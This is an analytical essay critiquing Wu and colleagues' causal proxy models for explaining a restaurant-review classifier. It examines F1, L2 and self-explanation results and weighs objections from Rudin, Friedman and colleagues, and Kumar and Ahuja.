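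The GPT-2 results show that a proxy with a better task score can be a worse copy of N. The hidden-state proxy trained on human edits has an F1 of 0.68, while N has 0.65, so the proxy must rate some reviews differently from N. The higher F1 is an improvement for anyone who wants accurate ratings, but the differences are a problem for someone who wants the proxy to explain why N gave a review two stars.

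### An accurate classifier that explains nothing

The clearest evidence comes from a baseline in which Wu and colleagues used N, without further training, as its own hidden-state proxy. The table compares this baseline with the proxy trained on human edits and with a network with random weights.

| Explained model | F1: untouched N | F1: trained proxy | F1: random weights | L2: untouched N | L2: trained proxy | L2: random weights |
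|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The untouched BERT classifier and the trained proxy have almost the same F1, 0.70 and 0.69, but the classifier's L2 error is 0.80 and the proxy's is 0.45. The untouched classifier is N, so it has perfect factual agreement with N, yet it predicts the effect of a concept change hardly better than a network that can't classify reviews. For both BERT and RoBERTa, these two networks differ by more than 0.6 in F1 but by only 0.01 in L2 error.

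The other distances show that the swap hardly changes the output of the untouched RoBERTa or BERT. If a swap had no effect on the output, the predicted effect would be zero, and L2 and NormDiff would both equal the size of the measured effect. The two scores are in fact close, at 0.84 and 0.83 for RoBERTa and 0.80 and 0.76 for BERT. They could also be close if the predicted effect had the right direction but the wrong size, but the cosine distances of 0.93 and 0.86 rule that out. The swap probably has so little effect because later layers can still get the old verdict from the rest of the review. A user who relied on these swaps would conclude that neither food nor service matters much to N.

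The two scores are further apart in GPT-2 (0.65 and 0.57) and the LSTM (0.73 and 0.59), so the swap has some effect, but usually the wrong one, with cosine distances of 0.61 and 0.74. The untouched GPT-2 and LSTM have lower L2 errors than the random network, by 0.08 and 0.09. The trained proxies lower the error by another 0.24 and 0.19 with almost no change in F1, so the untouched models' smaller improvements may not come from their accuracy.

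A bad result on this test was to be expected, because nobody had trained N for these swaps. The test also covers only the hidden-state design. Without further training, N can't serve as an input-based proxy either, because the new tokens would have random values that it had never learned to use, but Wu and colleagues don't report a score for that case.

The table could also support the best version of the argument for the proxies, since training cut the error for BERT from 0.80 to 0.45 and lowered F1 by only 0.01. It still shows that explainability can't be inferred from accuracy, because someone who knew only the F1 scores could not tell the trained proxy from the useless one.

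Among the trained proxies, better task performance doesn't reliably mean better explanations. The input-based LSTM proxy has a higher F1 after training on sampled pairs than after training on human edits (0.60 against 0.54), but its error when explaining N is also higher (0.66 against 0.52).

### How a proxy explains itself

If P replaces N, users need explanations of P. Wu and colleagues test these with self-explanation, in which P takes N's place throughout the ICaCE-Error. The measured effect becomes the change in P's own output when P reads the edited review, and P's output on the original also replaces N's in the prediction. For the input-based design, the comparison is between

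$$\mathcal{P}(\tilde{x}) - \mathcal{P}(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{P}(x;\, t_{C_i \leftarrow c'}) - \mathcal{P}(x)$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the human edit and $t_{C_i \leftarrow c'}$ is the token for the change. The shared term cancels, so the L2 error is the distance between P's output on the edited review and P's output on the original with the token added. For the hidden-state design, a swap takes the place of the token.

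No loss trains P's output with the token to match P's ordinary output on the edited review. The two become closer only because both move towards N's output on the edited review. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IN}}$ moves the output with the token, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mimic}}$ moves the ordinary output when the edited review appears in training as an original.

P should find it easier to explain itself than to explain N, because any departure from N that appears in both outputs cancels.

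Each cell in the table gives the proxy's L2 error when it explains N, followed by its L2 error when it explains itself.

| Proxy's starting model | Sampled pairs: input-based | Sampled pairs: hidden-state | Human edits: input-based | Human edits: hidden-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.42 | 0.45, 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.46, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.37 |
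| GPT-2 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.51, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.38 | 0.41, 0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.64, 0.41 | 0.52, 0.46 | 0.54, 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues report that both designs explain themselves better than they explain N, but their scores don't show this for every version. The hidden-state design with human edits does better at explaining itself on all twelve scores (three distances for each of four models). The hidden-state design with sampled pairs and the input-based design with human edits each do better on ten. The input-based design with sampled pairs has the same twelve scores whether it explains itself or N, and even the printed standard deviations are identical.

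This proxy's ordinary outputs may have stayed almost exactly the same as N's, so that replacing N with P made no visible difference. The F1 scores fit this explanation, because they equal N's for all four models. It would still be surprising for all twelve averages and standard deviations to match to two decimal places, given that training on human edits shifts the L2 scores by 0.03 to 0.06. The other possibility is a mistake, such as an evaluation that still used N's outputs, or scores copied from the earlier table. The rate of factual agreement between P and N would help settle the question. Until someone reports it, these twelve scores are not evidence that the proxy explains itself better than it explains N.

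The self-explanation scores also set a minimum on the factual disagreement between P and N, which the paper doesn't report. By the triangle inequality, P's error when it explains N can't exceed its self-explanation error plus the distance between the two models' outputs on the edited reviews. For the hidden-state LSTM proxy trained on sampled pairs, that distance must average at least $0.64 - 0.41 = 0.23$, which is equivalent to moving 16 percentage points of probability from one rating to another on a typical review. For the hidden-state BERT proxy trained on human edits, the minimum is 0.07, or 5 points. The real distances could be much larger. Some proxies are therefore clearly different classifiers from the N they started from, even where the F1 scores are close.

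### A low error can come from duller outputs

The hidden-state design has a lower self-explanation L2 error than the input-based design in all eight comparisons. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on swaps localises information about the concepts. With human edits, however, the difference is only 0.02 to 0.04, and only the LSTM's is clearly larger than the variation between runs. With sampled pairs, the difference is larger for BERT (0.11), GPT-2 (0.14) and the LSTM (0.25), but only 0.03 for RoBERTa.

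A proxy can lose accuracy and still get a better self-explanation score. With sampled pairs, the BERT results show the reverse of the untouched classifier's pattern. The hidden-state proxy has a lower F1 than the input-based proxy (0.67 against 0.70) but seems to explain itself better, with an L2 error of 0.52 against 0.63. The difference in F1 is close to what chance could produce over three runs. The LSTM shows the same pattern more clearly, with an F1 of 0.56 against 0.60 and an L2 error of 0.41 against 0.66.

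Poor task performance could even make a proxy easier to explain. The easiest classifier to explain is one that gives every review the same output. The predicted and actual effects on its output are both zero, so its L2 error is zero. Measuring task performance is still useful for ruling out such a classifier, because a constant output gives a very low F1.

Accuracy doesn't rule out milder versions of the problem. If each of a proxy's probabilities is moved halfway towards 0.2, the value it would have if all five ratings were equally likely, then probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20 become 0.11, 0.14, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20. The top rating is still four stars, and it doesn't change for any other review either, so F1 stays the same. But every difference between two outputs is halved, which halves the self-explanation L2 error and NormDiff even though the proxy is only less confident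 and no easier to understand.

Cosine distance would not change if a proxy's outputs only became less extreme, so it provides a check. From the input-based to the hidden-state BERT proxy, both trained on sampled pairs, L2 falls by 17% and NormDiff by 15%, but cosine distance falls only from 0.46 to 0.45. This is roughly the pattern we would see if the hidden-state proxy's outputs were about a sixth less extreme and its explanations no better. For the LSTM, cosine distance falls from 0.50 to 0.42, so at least part of that improvement probably reflects better predictions. Wu and colleagues don't report the proxies' confidence, which would help separate the two causes.

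A hidden-state proxy may also explain its own predictions better because its training makes it rely more on the four concepts than N does. If P learned to ignore a complaint about prices, its ratings might become less accurate while the effects of changes in food and service on those ratings became easier to predict. This could be a reasonable trade-off for a deployed system, but it would change what the system does.

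Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the proxies explain their own behaviour "extremely well". The best self-explanation error for a BERT proxy is 0.38, equivalent to putting 27 percentage points of probability on the wrong rating. The untouched BERT's scores suggest that an edit changes N's output by about 0.8 on the same scale. If an edit changes P's output about as much as N's, P's typical error is almost half the size of the effect it is supposed to predict.

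### Explaining N and replacing N are different aims

Suppose N's low ratings led a booking website to drop a restaurant from its recommendations last month, and the owner wants to know whether complaints about the service were responsible. Replacing N with P today doesn't answer her question, because the ratings came from N. P can help answer it only if it is faithful to N, however easily P's own ratings can be explained.

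If the website wants a better system for future reviews, P replaces N and no longer has to match it. P needs to rate reviews accurately and give correct answers about its own ratings. The website would also have to repeat on P any other tests it had run on N, such as a test of whether ratings are fair to different cuisines.

The accuracy of the proxies trained on human edits should also be compared with that of models trained in the ordinary way on the same texts. These proxies use far more texts than N did, but they learn N's ratings of those texts instead of the human ones. This is necessary for explaining N, but it wastes the human ratings if the goal is to replace N. With ordinary training on the same texts, Abraham and colleagues' BERT and LSTM reached F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.68. The proxies score 0.03 to 0.04 lower for BERT and 0.09 to 0.14 lower for the LSTM. This objection doesn't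 apply to the proxies trained on sampled pairs, which use only N's own training texts.

A developer who wanted a replacement for N could recover some of that accuracy by keeping the tokens or swaps but training P towards the human rating of each text, or towards a mixture of human ratings and N's outputs. The developer could also add a loss that directly penalizes differences between P's output with the token and its output on the edited review. Wu and colleagues tried neither, since they designed the proxies primarily to explain N.

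Whether a proxy is "more explainable" also depends on what it is compared with. One alternative is for the website to keep N and have a language model rewrite the review whenever someone asks a question. When both methods use human edits, the hidden-state proxies' L2 errors in explaining themselves are 0.07 to 0.11 lower than those of GPT-3's rewrites in explaining N. The proxies also do better on cosine distance, by 0.04 to 0.10, so less confident outputs are probably not the only reason for their lower errors. This is the best quantitative evidence for replacing N, and it doesn't involve F1.

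The comparison is still incomplete. GPT-3 could also have rewritten reviews for P, and its rewrites might have predicted P's reactions as well as the swaps did, but Wu and colleagues don't report this. About 4,000 rewrites cost roughly $50, or a little over one cent each, so avoiding them saves little compared with the work of training and testing a new classifier.

### What remains opaque after replacement

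P has as many layers as N and nearly the same number of weights, so replacing N with P doesn't make the deployed network any simpler. It does let users ask about four concepts, which are food, service, ambiance and noise level. If a review complains only about the price and P gives it two stars, a user can ask what P would have done if the review had praised any of these four, but the answers wouldn't show that the price caused the low rating. The hidden-state design also gives word attributions, but the food score for the published example changed sign between versions of the proxy.

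Other models build the explanation into the prediction. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a value for each concept and then computes its output only from those values. Kumar and Ahuja distinguish these models from concept-based explanations of existing networks because bottleneck models are meant to replace the original network. They argue that merging the explanation with the model removes the need to check whether the two match.

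A proxy doesn't get that benefit. P computes its ordinary rating in one run and its explanation in another, which adds a token or swaps hidden states, and the explanation can be wrong about how P would rate an edited review. The self-explanation errors measure how far off it is. Like a concept bottleneck model, a hidden-state proxy gives each concept its own place, but each place holds 192 numbers instead of one readable value. In BERT and RoBERTa, information can also bypass those places. But P can use anything in the review, such as the price complaint, which a bottleneck with four concepts would have to ignore.

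Even a concept bottleneck model can be wrong about edited texts. If adding a complaint about a waiter also lowers the model's estimate for ambiance, changing only the service value will not predict the model's rating of the edited review. But the user can at least see all four concept estimates and how the model combines them.

### Objections to using one network to explain another

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to this whole family of methods. She argues that a second model perfectly faithful to the original would equal it, so nobody would need the original, and that in practice the second model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person affected by a decision may not know whether their case is in that 10%. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin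 recommends models that people can understand directly.

Wu and colleagues' proposal answers half of this objection. If P replaces N, the model being explained is the one in use. But Rudin wants the deployed model itself to be understandable, and P is as hard to read as N. A defender could reply that her case is strongest for data such as age or number of previous arrests, where each input already has a clear meaning. The individual words of a review have less stable meanings, and a readable model may be less accurate. Wu and colleagues could have tested this with the S-Learner, whose final step is a readable regression on four concept labels, but they report only how well it explains N, not its F1 as a classifier. The four labels may predict the star rating nearly as well as BERT does, which would make the argument for deploying P much weaker.

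Two models may also match on familiar inputs but differ on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on controlled tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on inputs like those in training, but less closely on tests of systematic generalisation, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. On these tests, the simplified version sometimes failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes did better than the original.

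P isn't a simplified version of N, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. P has the same architecture as N and starts from N's weights, which may help it generalise as N does. But the losses compare the two networks only on restaurant reviews from CEBaB, and nobody has compared them elsewhere. Reviews of takeaway meals, where "service" may mean a late courier, would be a natural test. If P has replaced N, differences between them on such reviews no longer matter in themselves. P's ratings and its explanations of those ratings still need to be accurate there, and a test on ordinary CEBaB reviews can't establish that either is.

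Kumar and Ahuja raise a different problem, the complexity of the step from an explanation to an output. They study methods that explain image classifiers with automatically discovered concepts, such as the wheel of a car. To check whether such an explanation is faithful, a researcher needs a surrogate, a function that computes the classifier's output from the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja argue that this function should be simple because it stands for the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If the surrogate is a complicated network, the explanation may get a high faithfulness score while the person still can't see how the concepts lead to the output.

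One test of explanation measures started with an explanation that should score perfectly, then randomised the importance of each concept, and finally randomised the concepts too. A good measure should give a worse score after each step. One existing measure still gave a perfect score after the first step because it never used the importances. Another, which trains a small neural network with about a million weights, gave 9% agreement with the classifier's top choice for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the completely random one.

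Kumar and Ahuja's measure uses a linear surrogate with no trained weights. When the importances were random, the surrogate's top choice still matched the classifier's 97.5% of the time, but its average error over all the outputs rose from 0 to 2.70. So even a simple surrogate can nearly always match the top choice after an important part of the explanation has become meaningless. F1 has a similar problem because it also depends only on the top choice.

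By their criteria, causal proxies get mixed results. The criteria require errors to be measured over all outputs, and the L2 version of ICaCE-Error covers all five ratings. They also require every part of an explanation to affect the score, and a hidden-state proxy's error does rise sharply when its source inputs are random. But the criteria also include simplicity, and P is a network with 12 layers.

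A defender can answer that the last criterion suits a different kind of explanation. Kumar and Ahuja's users have to work out how a list of concepts produces the prediction, while a proxy's users are simply told the effect, such as "terrible service would lower this rating by 1.3 stars". Simplicity can also reduce accuracy. The S-Learner is much easier to read than P, but it predicts N's responses much less well. Kumar and Ahuja can use a linear surrogate without losing anything because they examine only the classifier's final layer, which is itself linear, whereas a proxy has to predict the result of everything N does with the text.

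This reply works if the user wants to know what would change the rating. It doesn't help her understand how the network arrives at the rating, because she can't follow the steps behind P's answer and has to take it on trust. How far she should trust it depends on P's measured errors for the kinds of review and change she cares about, and P's F1 score doesn't show those errors.
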